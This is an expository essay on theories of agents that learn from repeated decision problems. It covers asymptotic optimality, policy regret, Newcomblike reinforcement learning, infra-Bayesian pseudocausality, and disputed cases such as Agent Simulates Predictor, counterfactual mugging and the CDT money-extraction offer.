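ADT is one of several theories of agents that face a problem many times and learn from the results. Learning theorists have proved guarantees for other agents of this kind and shown that some guarantees are impossible. Each guarantee depends on an assumption about which problems the agent will face or what counts as doing well. Like a definition of fairness, the assumption excludes the problems that would make the theorem false.

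### Acting optimally in the long run

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, asked whether an agent that starts with no knowledge of its environment could eventually learn to act as well as possible in it. They considered every deterministic environment that a program can run. In each round, the agent takes an action and gets a reward between 0 and 1. A policy's value at a given time is a weighted average of future rewards, usually with less weight on later ones.

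They defined two standards:

- An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment in the class, the gap between the best achievable value and the value of its own policy shrinks to zero.
- It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over all rounds so far shrinks to zero. Such an agent can go on making bad mistakes forever, as long as they become rare enough.

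No agent meets the strong standard, at least if a program can compute the weights. Suppose one did, and put it in an environment where "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" always gives 0. The best policy is to go up every time, so there must be some time *T* after which the agent never goes down for a long run of rounds, meaning a run that carries more than a quarter of the weight of its whole future. If each reward counts 1% less than the one before, a run of 29 rounds is long enough.

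A second environment is the same as the first until time *T*. After that, going down 29 times in a row unlocks a reward of 1 for going down, starting with the 29th time and lasting forever. The agent never goes down 29 times in a row, so it gets the same rewards as in the first environment and can't tell the two apart. Its policy is worth at most 1/2. Always going down would earn nothing for 28 rounds and 1 in every round after that. That policy is worth about 0.75, so the gap between the two never falls below 1/4.

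The rewards in the second environment depend only on actions already taken, so it passes even the narrowest test of fairness. Its designer must know the agent well enough to choose *T*, but the agent loses for the ordinary reason that it stopped exploring too soon.

The weak standard lets an agent keep exploring, but no computable agent meets it either. The proof uses a negated-policy problem. In each round, the environment runs the agent's program on the history so far, then gives a reward of 0 for the action the program picks and 1 for any other action. The agent therefore never earns any reward, while the best policy earns 1 in every round.

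Lattimore and Hutter note that this construction generally fails against an incomputable agent, meaning one that no program can run. The environment would have to compute the agent's choices, so it would also be incomputable and fall outside the class. They then construct an incomputable agent that meets the weak standard when rewards are discounted by a fixed percentage each round. So the guarantee holds if the agent can compute things that none of its environments can. This fits Christiano's complaint that the rival in a negated-policy problem wins only by computing for longer.

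An incomputable agent can still fail to meet the weak standard. Hutter had conjectured that AIXI met it, but Laurent Orseau showed that AIXI fails because it eventually stops exploring. No agent meets the standard if the weights on later rewards shrink so slowly that its planning horizon grows in proportion to its age, because checking for a hidden reward would then use up a fixed share of its life.

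Both standards measure the gap from the agent's current situation. An agent that has walked into a trap it can't escape therefore counts as optimal, because no other policy would do better from there. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this limitation.

### An adversary that never forgets the first move

Researchers in online learning usually judge a learner by its regret. In each round, the learner picks an action and suffers a loss between 0 and 1, set by a rule that an adversary has already fixed. The learner's regret is the difference between its total loss and the total loss from some fixed action. Regret is easy to interpret if the loss in each round depends only on that round's action. An adaptive adversary can also make the loss depend on earlier actions, which gives two ways to calculate the loss the fixed action would have produced.

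Write *f*ₜ(*x*₁, …, *x*ₜ) for the loss in round *t* after the actions *x*₁ to *x*ₜ, and *X*₁, *X*₂ and so on for what the learner actually did. The usual regret compared with action *y* is the expected value of

Σₜ [*f*ₜ(*X*₁, …, *X*ₜ) − *f*ₜ(*X*₁, …, *X*ₜ₋₁, *y*)].

The second term keeps the learner's real history and changes only the current action. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, object that nobody could ever be in this situation in every round, since playing *y* throughout would have produced a different history. They propose policy regret, which is the expected value of

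Σₜ [*f*ₜ(*X*₁, …, *X*ₜ) − *f*ₜ(*y*, …, *y*)].

In both cases, the learner's regret is the maximum value over all *y*. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) also states that the usual measure of regret has no natural interpretation against an adaptive adversary.

The two measures can differ widely, as in a simple version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor expects the learner to repeat its last choice and fills the opaque box accordingly. Given the history, taking both boxes always pays $1,000 more. So by the usual measure, a learner that always takes both has no regret, and one that always takes only the opaque box has a regret of $1,000 a round. Under policy regret, the one-boxer has essentially no regret and the two-boxer has a regret of $999,000 a round. The usual measure compares choices given the history, as CDT does, while policy regret compares whole policies.

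No learner can keep its policy regret low against every adaptive adversary. Suppose a learner plays red in the first round with some probability *p* above zero. The adversary assigns no loss in the first round. In every later round, it assigns a loss of 1 if the learner opened with red, and 0 otherwise. Over *T* rounds the learner's expected loss is *p* × (*T* − 1), while always playing another action, green, would result in no loss. A learner that opens by tossing a fair coin between red and green has an expected loss of 500 over 1,001 rounds, whatever it does after the first. Its usual regret is zero, because all actions have the same loss in any given round.

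This adversary doesn't need to know anything about the learner. Suppose opening with red causes permanent ruin in one game, and opening with green causes it in another. A learner with only these two actions has at least an even chance of ruin in one of the games, however it makes decisions, because it can't find out which game it is in until it has moved.

Arora and colleagues mention another adversary that is much more like a negated-policy problem. EXP3 is a popular learning algorithm that gives each action a probability and adjusts the probabilities as losses come in. The adversary copies EXP3's calculations and sets each action's loss equal to the probability that EXP3 would give it. EXP3 ends up spreading its choices evenly, so with two actions it loses about 1/2 a round. But if a player always takes the same action, its average loss shrinks towards zero, because the copied calculations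 give that action less and less probability.

To get a guarantee, Arora and colleagues assume that the adversary's memory is limited, so that losses depend only on the current action and the *m* before it. The learner plays each action for a batch of *τ* rounds and treats the average loss as the result of a single round. After the first *m* rounds of a batch, the adversary remembers nothing except the current action, so the learner sees what that action would cost if it had always played it. Suppose the original learning algorithm has a usual regret of at most *R*(*J*) over *J* rounds. If *τ* is larger than *m*, the batched version has a policy regret of at most

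*τ* × *R*(*T*/*τ*) + *T* × *m*/*τ* + *τ*.

The first term is the usual regret over the batches. The second covers the misleading rounds at the start of each batch, and the third covers an unfinished batch at the end. For example, if *R*(*J*) is √*J* and the adversary remembers one earlier action, batches of 100 over a million rounds give a bound of 10,000 + 10,000 + 100, or about 0.02 a round. With batches of the right length, the total bound grows in proportion to *T*^(2/3), so the average per round shrinks to zero.

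In the version of Newcomb's problem above, this learner would find that long runs of one-boxing pay almost $1,000,000 a round, and would learn to take one box. The assumption about memory also allows a negated-policy problem aimed at a fixed theory other than the learner's own. The larger prize is then always on the same button, so any competent learner will find it. The assumption excludes problems with permanent consequences, which are common in real life and have little to do with fairness.

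### When rewards depend on the policy itself

A better predictor would know the learner's current policy instead of guessing from its past choices. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies learners that face such a predictor. In a "Newcomblike decision process", the reward can depend on the agent's probability of choosing each action as well as on the action it takes. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car. If the car chose at random each day between careful and aggressive driving, careful days would probably look better. But once other drivers know that the car is always careful, they may cut it off more often, which shrinks the advantage.

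The learners in the paper, like many standard algorithms, estimate the reward of each action from experience and increasingly take the action with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues adapt Jeffrey's ratificationism to describe the policies these learners can settle on. A policy is strongly ratifiable if every action it ever takes has the highest expected reward, given that the agent is following that policy. They prove that if a learner settles on a policy and its estimates for all actions become accurate, the policy is strongly ratifiable. Otherwise another action would eventually have a higher estimate, and the learner would move towards it.

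In Newcomb's problem, the only strongly ratifiable policy earns half as much as the best one. In the paper's version, let *p* be the probability that the agent takes one box. One-boxing is then worth 10*p* on average and two-boxing is worth 10*p* + 5, so the policy earns 5 + 5*p* on average. The best policy is to always take one box, which earns 10. But two-boxing is worth 5 more than one-boxing for any given *p*, so the only strongly ratifiable policy is to always take both, which earns 5.

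A learner that stops exploring can avoid this, because it may never find out what taking both boxes would pay. The theorem then guarantees only weak ratifiability, which means all the actions the policy still takes are equally good. Any policy that always takes the same action, such as always one-boxing, meets this condition.

A strongly ratifiable policy exists if rewards change continuously with the policy, but may not exist otherwise. For example, in one version of the ten-box problem, Omega puts the money in the box the agent is least likely to choose. A strongly ratifiable policy would always have to choose the box with the money, but a box the agent always chooses can't be the one it is least likely to choose.

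A learner may be unable to reach a ratifiable policy even when one exists. In the paper's version of Death in Damascus, surviving is worth 10 and dying is worth 0, and Death chooses each city with the same probability as the agent. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, which earns 5 on average and is also the best policy. ε-greedy learners, a common type, take the action with the highest estimated reward except in a small share of rounds, ε, when they try something else. The table shows the results for such a learner when ε is 1%.

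| Current policy | Value of staying in Damascus | Value of fleeing to Aleppo | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay 99% of the time | 0.1 | 9.9 | 0.198 |
| Flee 99% of the time | 9.9 | 0.1 | 0.198 |

Whichever city the learner favours, the other gives a higher reward, so the learner's estimates eventually make it switch. It can never settle on an even split, because it always strongly favours one of the cities. Over many rounds it may visit both equally often, but Death still finds it nearly every time.

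A softmax learner gives every action some probability, and more to those that look better, so it can mix. Bell and colleagues simulated one in a version of Death in Damascus where meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. The learner reliably found this policy if it became more decisive slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also constructed a problem with three actions and proved that such a learner never settles in it. The only ratifiable policy there is an even mix, and the learner tends to move away from that mix after getting close.

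They suspect that the same happens in a version of rock-paper-scissors where the opponent plays each move as often as the agent does. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. An agent that always played rock would draw every time and score 0, while one that played all three moves equally often would average −3. But a learner that mostly plays rock learns that paper usually wins, and once it switches to mostly playing paper, it learns that scissors usually wins. In the simulations, ε-greedy learners kept cycling through the moves, and each cycle took longer than the last.

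None of these problems singles out a theory, since any two agents with the same policy get the same average reward. The learners fail because they score individual actions even though the rewards depend on the whole policy. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work on learners that score policies directly. These learners usually converge to the best policy they consider.

### Judging by the rewards an agent receives

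Besides changing what the learner scores, we can change what we ask of it. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) begin *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* with a problem they call the Simplified Adversarial Offer. Option A pays 1/2. Option B pays 1 if the agent's program chooses A in this problem and 0 otherwise.

An agent that doesn't randomise has regret of at least 1/2 in every round here, so its average regret can't vanish. If it takes A, then B would have paid 1. If it takes B, it gets nothing, and A would have paid 1/2. The agent also can't know in advance what both options pay, just as Yudkowsky's Gloria couldn't in a negated-policy problem aimed at her.

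Oesterheld and colleagues therefore propose a criterion that leaves out what the untaken option would have paid. In each round, the agent chooses an option and estimates the reward it will get. It also has a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are no higher on average than the rewards it receives.
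- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent has to test it by following its recommendation in some rounds. In those rounds, the total of the rewards minus the promises must fall without limit.

Together, these conditions mean that an agent can turn down a better promise only if following that hypothesis has repeatedly been disappointing.

In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, a hypothesis that recommends A and promises 1/2 is always right, so the agent can't keep rejecting it. The agent's estimate must therefore be at least 1/2 in all but finitely many rounds. By the first condition, it must also earn 1/2 on average, which it can do only by taking A almost every time. Another hypothesis might recommend B and promise 1, but the agent gets nothing whenever it tests this. The criterion doesn't count what B would have paid in the rounds when the agent took A,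 even if that was 1.

The general theorem applies when, in every round, some option would pay at least *L* if the agent took it, and an efficient program can identify the option and the amount. The agent's average reward is then at least *L* in the long run. In Newcomb's problem, the agent learns to take one box. In the shiny-box problem aimed at the agent itself, it gets at least $10 a round on average, although anyone else could collect $1,000 from the other box. The theorem doesn't need to exclude negated-policy problems because, unlike the theorem about ADT, it doesn't guarantee that the agent will do as well as any other agent.

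An agent with a source of randomness that the problem can't predict can make its average regret vanish even in the Simplified Adversarial Offer. Oesterheld and colleagues still reject vanishing regret as a goal, and they explain why with a version of Newcomb's problem. If the agent takes one box with probability *p*, one-boxing is worth 1/4 + *p*/2, and two-boxing is worth *p*/4 more.

| | Always takes one box | Always takes both |
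|---|---|---|
| Reward received | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Value of the other option | 1 | 1/4 |
| Regret | 1/4 | 0 |

The agent that minimises its regret also gets the smallest possible reward. Defenders of CDT could again reply that the two-boxer had worse options. Oesterheld and colleagues say their own agents generally agree with EDT in such problems.

Some computable agents meet the criterion. In each round, hypotheses bid in an auction for control of the agent. The winner pays the reward it promised and collects the actual reward, so a hypothesis that keeps promising more than it earns runs out of money. Each hypothesis also receives a small regular allowance, so it can eventually bid again.

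The agent needs slightly more computing time than its hypotheses. Otherwise, a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice in advance, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never follow this recommendation, so it would never test the hypothesis. This is the negated-policy construction with a hypothesis in place of the setter.

The criterion is undemanding in some ways. An agent that opens badly against the adversary that never forgets the first move gets nothing from then on, yet it still meets the criterion, because every hypothesis that predicts a higher reward fails when tested. The criterion also allows many different outcomes when two such agents play each other. They can learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, but the theory doesn't imply that they will.

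### Predictions that nothing ever tests

The usual guarantees for Bayesian learners assume that one of the learner's hypotheses describes the world exactly. This can't be true if the world contains something that predicts the learner, because the learner would need a complete model of something that models it. Infra-Bayesianism, which the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, drops this assumption. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, so it can describe some features of the world and leave others open. One hypothesis about a sequence of bits might be that every even-numbered bit is 0, with no claim about the others. The learner chooses the policy with the best expected result in the worst case its hypotheses allow.

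On AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Kosoy explained how such an agent deals with a predictor. The agent's hypothesis does not specify what the predictor expects, but it treats a false prediction as impossible by assigning an infinitely good outcome to any action that contradicts the prediction. Because the agent plans for the worst case, it can ignore false predictions, which are never the worst case. It therefore chooses the policy that is best if the prediction is right, which is also the policy UDT recommends.

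*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* presents a theorem about this approach. It defines a Newcombian problem by two functions. One takes a policy and the observations so far and returns probabilities for the next observation. The other assigns each complete history a loss between 0 and 1. The agent's model initially leaves the predicted policy open. While the agent acts as predicted, the model gives the same probabilities as the problem. If the agent does anything else, the model reaches a contradiction, which the post represents by letting probabilities add up to less than 1. The missing amount is the probability of a contradiction and adds nothing to the expected loss.

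For Newcomb's problem, let the loss be 0 for getting $1,000,000 and 1 for getting $1,000.

| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | 0 | contradiction, counted as 0 | 0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | contradiction, counted as 0 | 1 | 1 |

The agent takes one box. A learner whose hypotheses include this model can have low regret in the repeated problem only if it learns to do the same.

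The method fails in Drescher's variant with two transparent boxes, where the predictor fills the big box only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the box full. If the predictor wrongly expects the agent to take the $1,000, it leaves the big box empty, so the agent never sees a full box and never contradicts the prediction. The worst case is therefore an empty box whatever the agent would have done with a full one, and the agent is indifferent between the policy that earns $1,000,000 and one that earns $1,000.

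The pseudocausality condition excludes this problem. A problem satisfies it if every suboptimal policy differs from every optimal one in some situation that has nonzero probability under the suboptimal policy. In Drescher's variant, an agent that would always take both boxes finds the big one empty and takes both. An agent with an optimal policy could also take both on finding the big box empty. The two policies then differ only when the big box is full, which the first agent never sees, but the optimal policy earns $999,000 more.

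In the AXRP interview, Kosoy described pseudocausality as a fairness condition. The environment may punish an agent for what it will do later, or for what it would have done if a coin had landed differently, but not for what it would do in a situation that has no chance of arising.

*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* proves that pseudocausality is sufficient for the agent's model to lead it to the right policy. As the agent gives more and more weight to future repetitions of the problem, the lowest worst-case loss in the model approaches the lowest loss that any policy can achieve in the problem. Policies that are optimal for the model in this limit are also optimal for the problem.

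The post applies the condition to several problems.

| Problem | Best policy | Satisfies pseudocausality? |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | take one box | yes |
| Counterfactual mugging: on heads, the predictor asks for $100; on tails, it pays $10,000 if the agent would have paid on heads | pay | yes |
| Transparent boxes, with the big one empty only if the agent would take both on seeing it empty | take one box if it is empty, both if it is full | yes |
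| Transparent boxes, with the big one full only if the agent would take one on seeing it full | take one box if it is full | no |
| The same, but the predictor sometimes fills the big box for an agent that would take both | take one box if it is full | yes |

CDT and EDT agents both refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging because they have already seen the coin land heads. A policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average.

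The last row shows that a little noise restores the guarantee. Suppose that in 1% of rounds, the predictor fills the box for an agent it expects to take both. If the predictor is wrong about the agent, the agent will eventually see a full box, leave the $1,000 and contradict the prediction. The chance that this never happens in 500 rounds is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. The agent can therefore disregard the possibility that the predictor is wrong about it in every round. In a single round, though, the model still assigns equal value to leaving the $1,000 and taking it.

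Noise in the agent's own actions can have the same effect, though the agent does slightly worse as a result. Kosoy found this solution a little "hacky", but noted that learning algorithms often need to act at random anyway to explore. She wasn't sure whether the problem needed solving, since pseudocausality might already be a good enough definition of fairness.

Anyone who thinks Parfit's hitchhiker is a fair problem would find that hard to accept. If the driver always predicts correctly, a traveller who wouldn't pay never reaches the town where they would refuse, so the problem fails the condition. It passes if the driver occasionally gives a lift to someone who won't pay. A real driver surely would, but it seems odd for the problem's fairness to depend on that.

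Pseudocausality doesn't exclude a negated-policy problem aimed at a fixed theory, because people who press red and people who press green act differently in a situation they all face. A setter who runs the infra-Bayesian agent's own program in every round is a harder case. Kosoy points out that an agent's hypotheses have to be easier to compute than the agent itself, so none of them can predict where the larger prize will be. The agent can still use a hypothesis that leaves this open, but that guarantees only the smaller prize. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that the agent has the right model, not by requiring pseudocausality.

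Kosoy later said that pseudocausality isn't quite the right condition for infra-Bayesian physicalism, the subject of AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). In this version of the theory, hypotheses describe the physical world and the computations in it, instead of the agent's own actions and observations. She thought such an agent would take one box in a repeated version of Drescher's variant, which pseudocausality excludes. But it could still depart from UDT in more complicated problems.

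In one of her examples, the agent presses button A or button B and then faces Newcomb's problem. Omega fills the opaque box only if the agent would take one box whichever button it pressed. The agent can't randomise. A UDT agent takes one box. A physicalist agent might take both, because it regards an agent that pressed the other button as "not really me" and so thinks that Omega can't predict what that agent would do.

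## Disputed cases put to the tests

Most people in this debate accept Newcomb's problem as a test of decision theories and reject the negated-policy problem. They disagree about cases involving a predictor that is weaker than the agent, a payment that depends on how a coin might have landed, and an opponent who gives way to a rock but not to a person. They also disagree about a more ordinary case in which a seller uses predictions to make a profit.

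### A predictor the agent can outthink

Agent Simulates Predictor uses the same boxes as Newcomb's problem, but the predictor is a modest program and the agent has enough computing power to run it. The agent can therefore find out whether the opaque box is full. Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more either way, so the agent takes both. The predictor can't run the agent, but it can infer that an agent who knows what is in the box will take both, so it leaves the box empty and the agent gets $1,000. A slower agent that couldn't run the predictor might have taken one box and earned $1,000,000.

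*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* describes a formal version by Vladimir Slepnev. The agent searches for proofs in the same way as his modal UDT, using PA and reading proofs of any length. The predictor reads proofs only up to a fixed length, but it uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are strong enough to show that whatever PA proves is true. The agent loses as follows:

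1. The predictor's search is finite, so PA can prove how it ends by tracing every step.
2. If the predictor fills the box, the agent finds a proof that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000, and takes both.
3. If the predictor leaves the box empty, the best payoff the agent can prove is $1,000 for taking both, so again it takes both.
4. ZFC has a short proof that the agent takes both boxes in either case. The predictor finds this proof and leaves the box empty.

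If we swap the two proof systems, the agent wins the $1,000,000. The agent now uses ZFC with a limit on proof length, while the predictor uses PA with no limit. ZFC has a short proof that the predictor will predict one-boxing exactly when the agent takes one box. The agent therefore proves that taking one box pays $1,000,000, and takes one box.

One commenter noted that in the losing version, the agent can't prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so taking both boxes may be the right choice for it. The commenter still worried that PA proves that one-boxing would pay nothing and doesn't prove that it would pay $1,000,000.

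The main argument that the problem is unfair is that the payoff depends on how the agent computes its choice. Suppose one agent always takes only the opaque box, and another does the same after a calculation too long for the predictor to follow. In Slepnev's version, the predictor leaves the box empty if it finds no proof of what the agent will choose. The first agent gets $1,000,000 and the second gets nothing, so the problem isn't extensional.

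Slepnev has defined three classes of problems that are fair to UDT, using single-player game trees, programs with a halting oracle, and formulas of provability logic. He considers the three basically equivalent, and Agent Simulates Predictor doesn't fit into any of them. He hasn't found a similar class for ordinary programs with limited time.

Kosoy doubts that the purely logical version is fair. She once joked about a "predictor" made of one line of code that always defects, with a comment saying that it defects only because it knows you will. If we keep weakening the predictor, we end up with something like this, which predicts nothing. At some point before that, the agent should stop taking the predictor's predictions into account.

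On the other side, Wei Dai thinks Drescher devised the problem as a simplified model of bargaining. In Wei Dai's own game, a person and a UDT program each write a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, both get nothing. The person has heard that the program is an excellent predictor, so they write 9. The program foresees this and writes 1. The program does worse because it can predict its opponent, and people do bargain with opponents who know them well.

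### Whether repetition makes it fair

One forum commenter argues that Agent Simulates Predictor looks fair if we imagine a long series of such problems. The agent and the predictor both have access to the history of earlier rounds, and the predictor is a logical inductor, which learns from patterns. If the agent consistently follows some policy, the predictor will eventually learn it, whatever the agent's source code, and the payoff will then depend only on the policy.

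Kosoy agrees when the predictor learns from the agent's choices. The agent will find out that a long run of one-boxing gets the box filled, and will settle on one-boxing. But if the predictor analyses only the agent's source code, the agent will settle on taking both boxes.

Another researcher objected that repetition helps only if the agent cares enough about later rounds. Suppose the predictor expects the agent to repeat its last choice. Taking one box costs $1,000 now and brings $1,000,000 in the next round, so the agent should take both only if it values money in the next round at less than a thousandth of money now. That is very steep discounting, but the objection also applies to any agent that knows it is facing its last round, because it has no later rounds to consider and the predictor can foresee this. Kosoy replied that the agent must have learned from some experience that the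 predictor is reliable. If it learned this from dealing with many predictors, it will also have learned that one-boxers find full boxes.

She also described a learner that can do well against a predictor that runs the agent's code. The prediction is accurate as long as the agent doesn't run any program that requires too much computation for the predictor to run. The agent can learn that if it avoids such programs and takes one box, the box will be full. Its extra computing power then does no harm, because the agent can choose not to use it.

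This makes the problem fair by counting the programs an agent runs as part of its behaviour. But Discrimination, the problem in which the box is empty for anyone who runs TDT, would then be fair too, since running TDT would also be part of the agent's behaviour. We could separate the two cases by letting payoffs depend on how long a calculation takes but not on what it calculates, though our reason for drawing the line there would be that it gives the answer we wanted.

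### Paying for a coin that has already landed

In the original version of counterfactual mugging, from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), Omega asks you for the $100 if a fair coin lands tails. On heads, Omega pays you the $10,000 only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. You know these rules, and the coin has landed tails.

The policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average, but Nesov rules out the easier reasons for paying once the coin has landed. You hear about the deal only then, so you couldn't have signed a contract that penalised you for refusing. You will never meet Omega again. He also stipulates that if there are many parallel worlds, the coin lands tails in nearly all of them, so you can't console yourself that another you has the $10,000.

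One commenter defended paying by imagining that the coin had landed heads and Omega had said, "Sorry, you would have refused." You would then wish you were the sort of person who pays, and being that sort of person means paying when the coin lands tails. Another replied that the coin has in fact landed tails, so paying can't bring anyone any money.

CDT and EDT recommend refusing to pay, as the second commenter would, while UDT recommends paying, as the first would. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, TDT's answer seems to be undefined, and even CDT seems to recommend paying if the offer keeps recurring.

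The case for paying seems clearer in one variant. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100, then gives you $10,000 if you would also have paid had it landed the other way. People who always pay leave with $9,900, while those who refuse leave with nothing. But an agent that knows it will decide the same way in both cases can treat its present choice as settling both. It then has an ordinary reason to pay, even if it doesn't care what would have happened had the coin landed differently. One forum writer suggested asking for $200 on tails and $100 on heads, so that the agent can't assume its two choices will match.

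Counterfactual mugging is fair if a fair problem may reward whole policies, but unfair if it may reward only actions, because when the coin lands heads nobody does anything, yet some people get $10,000 and others don't. The problem doesn't need a superhuman predictor. If Omega is right with probability *a* about payers and refusers alike, paying is the better policy when 10,000 × (2*a* − 1) is more than 100, that is, when *a* is above 50.5%.

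Kosoy isn't convinced that every sophisticated agent should be able to solve counterfactual mugging. An agent has to learn everything it knows about the world, and she doesn't see how it could learn from observation that Omega responds to what it would have done. Even if the offer recurred, an agent that had always paid on tails and always collected on heads might conclude that Omega rewards past payments. If the agent could bind itself in advance, it could test whether Omega pays agents that are bound to pay. Kosoy thinks such commitments would have to expire, and that an agent that suspected it might face such offers could build a successor able to make these commitments. The later infra-Bayesian theorem covers the repeated case, since counterfactual mugging satisfies pseudocausality, but it assumes that the agent already has the right model.

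A commenter on Nesov's post raised a different difficulty by inventing No-mega, who asks for nothing and gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Taken alone, No-mega's prize seems to fail Yudkowsky and Soares's test, because it depends on behaviour in a different problem. But suppose you have a box from which No-mega will emerge with probability *p*, and otherwise Omega. Now both belong to a single problem, and a policy for that problem includes your response to Omega. Paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − *p*) and refusing is worth $10,000 × *p*, so you should adopt a policy of paying only if *p* is below about 33%. (The comment gives 9/29, or about 31%, because it treats the larger prize as only ten times the smaller.)

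Defenders of paying replied that once you have met Omega, No-mega is no longer a serious possibility. But this reply depends on updating after an observation, which UDT is not supposed to do. One can still say that a world with Omega is much more likely than a world with both Omega and a watching No-mega. But No-mega also pays people who never meet Omega, so the answer depends on how likely each of them was to appear at all.

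### Giving way to a rock

*LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* uses a slightly different version of Wei Dai's bargaining game. LDT stands for logical decision theory, a collective name for TDT, UDT and FDT. Two players each ask for a whole number of dollars, at least $1. If the requests add up to $10 or less, both get what they asked for. Otherwise they get nothing.

According to the post, an LDT agent will ask a CDT agent for $9, leaving $1. Two LDT agents are in the same position, so they can average at most $5 each. But a rock with "$9" painted on it gets $9, because the LDT agent, like the responder in the earlier ultimatum game, gives way to a rock but not to a reasoning player. A reasoning player therefore can't get $9 by imitating the rock or building a robot that always asks for $9.

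The post then generalises the argument to any agent X, depending on what X does when it meets the $9 rock.

- If X always asks the rock for $1, consider the game against a copy of X. X averages at most $5, by symmetry, while the rock gets $9.
- If X sometimes asks the rock for more, consider the game against the rock. X gets nothing whenever it asks for more than $1, so it averages less than $1. A rock with "$1" painted on it always gets $1.

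So some rock beats every agent somewhere. The post concludes that no agent is rational in every problem, if rationality means winning.

The main reply in the thread is that this problem is unfair, no better than a game that pays $100 to anyone who has never followed LDT. The post's author answered that if playing against an LDT agent is unfair, LDT shouldn't count as a fair agent. Calling LDT the best theory for fair problems would then be like calling a hare the best racer in a race for tortoises. The author also suggested admitting an agent only if the game against it is a fair problem. The post's argument would still apply to every agent admitted.

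The author's answer seems right, because the loss doesn't depend on treating rocks specially. Suppose X asks for $1 whenever it predicts that its opponent will ask for $9, whoever the opponent is. The game against X then passes the same-action, same-payoff test, since anyone who asks for $9 gets $9. X still can't get $9 against its own copy, because both would have to ask for $9 and expect the other to ask for $1. Like Fiona, who has to act differently from her own copy, X faces an opponent chosen because it reasons as X does.

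Another participant suggested that an LDT agent would do better to yield only some of the time. If it yields to a demand for $9 with probability 55%, the other player averages $4.95, slightly less than a fair split, so nobody gains by carving "$9" on a rock. But the agent averages only $0.55 against the rock, when it could get $1 by always yielding, so it falls under the second case. That game is as fair as any other, because the demand on the rock is always $9 and the payoff depends only on what the agent writes.

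Another commenter denied that the rock wins in any sense that matters, since a real rock has no use for money. If a person put it there, the LDT agent is playing against that person and should treat the demand as theirs. A further reply was that someone designing an agent can't choose to build a natural rock. A machine built to ask for $9 because rocks do well would be refused, so LDT does no worse than anything we could have built instead. This defends LDT as a choice for designers, but the post's claim was about what the agents earn.

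### Boxes sold at a profit

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe a case that doesn't require Omega. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy. Both believe her prediction is 75% likely to be accurate. The buyer can't randomize in a way that the seller is unable to predict.

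The box the buyer chooses holds money only if the seller predicted his choice wrongly. On average, he gets 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 for his dollar, a loss of $0.25. EDT recommends buying nothing, and so do other theories that recommend one-boxing.

CDT recommends buying a box. The seller must have already put money in at least one box, because she can't have predicted that the buyer would buy both. His probabilities that each box is full therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. He values that box at $1.50 or more and expects a profit of at least $0.50. Once he has paid, he will agree with the seller that the box is probably empty.

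The seller can make the loss certain by offering on Monday to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer can't commit on Monday to buying nothing on Tuesday. He knows he will follow CDT and buy a box, and on Monday he expects that purchase to lose him $0.25. So he pays the $0.20, although he could have kept all his money by refusing both offers.

The offer still works if the seller is right less than 75% of the time, as long as she beats chance. If her accuracy is 1/2 + *ε*, she can replace the $3 with any amount between $2 and $2/(1 − 2*ε*). At 55% accuracy, she could put in $2.10. The buyer would then think one of the boxes is worth at least $1.05, but on average he would get 0.45 × $2.10, or about $0.95. Oesterheld and Conitzer compare this to rock-paper-scissors, in which most people fall into patterns. By October 2020, one online program had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds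 against people and won 61% more often than it lost.

A defender of CDT could say that the buyer should toss a coin. He would then choose the full box half the time and make $0.50 on average. But CDT never requires a coin toss, and allows one only when the options look equally good. And if the seller can see him toss the coin, she can empty both boxes when he does. Tossing it would then cause a loss, so a buyer who follows CDT won't toss it and will buy a box as before.

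Two other repairs help in part. A version of CDT that chooses whole policies would turn down the $0.20 offer, but it would still buy a box if that were the only decision. A buyer who is unsure which probabilities to use could judge each box by the least favorable ones. That buyer would buy neither box, but would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider the case devastating for orthodox CDT.

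### Whether a profitable trap can be pathological

The seller treats every buyer by the same rule, and anyone can avoid the loss by walking away, although her offer looks rigged because it catches CDT's followers and almost nobody else. Oesterheld and Conitzer stress that this differs from a problem that rewards people for using some other theory. Such a problem can leave a theory's followers poorer than their rivals, but it doesn't make them give up money they could have kept. In Skalse's problem, for example, followers who take the transparent box gain $1,000.

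The seller also has an ordinary reason to make the offer, since she could run it as a business for as long as she found people willing to buy. Newcomb's predictor and the setter of a negated-policy problem, by contrast, both give money away, and Omega in counterfactual mugging loses an average of $4,950 on each person who would pay.

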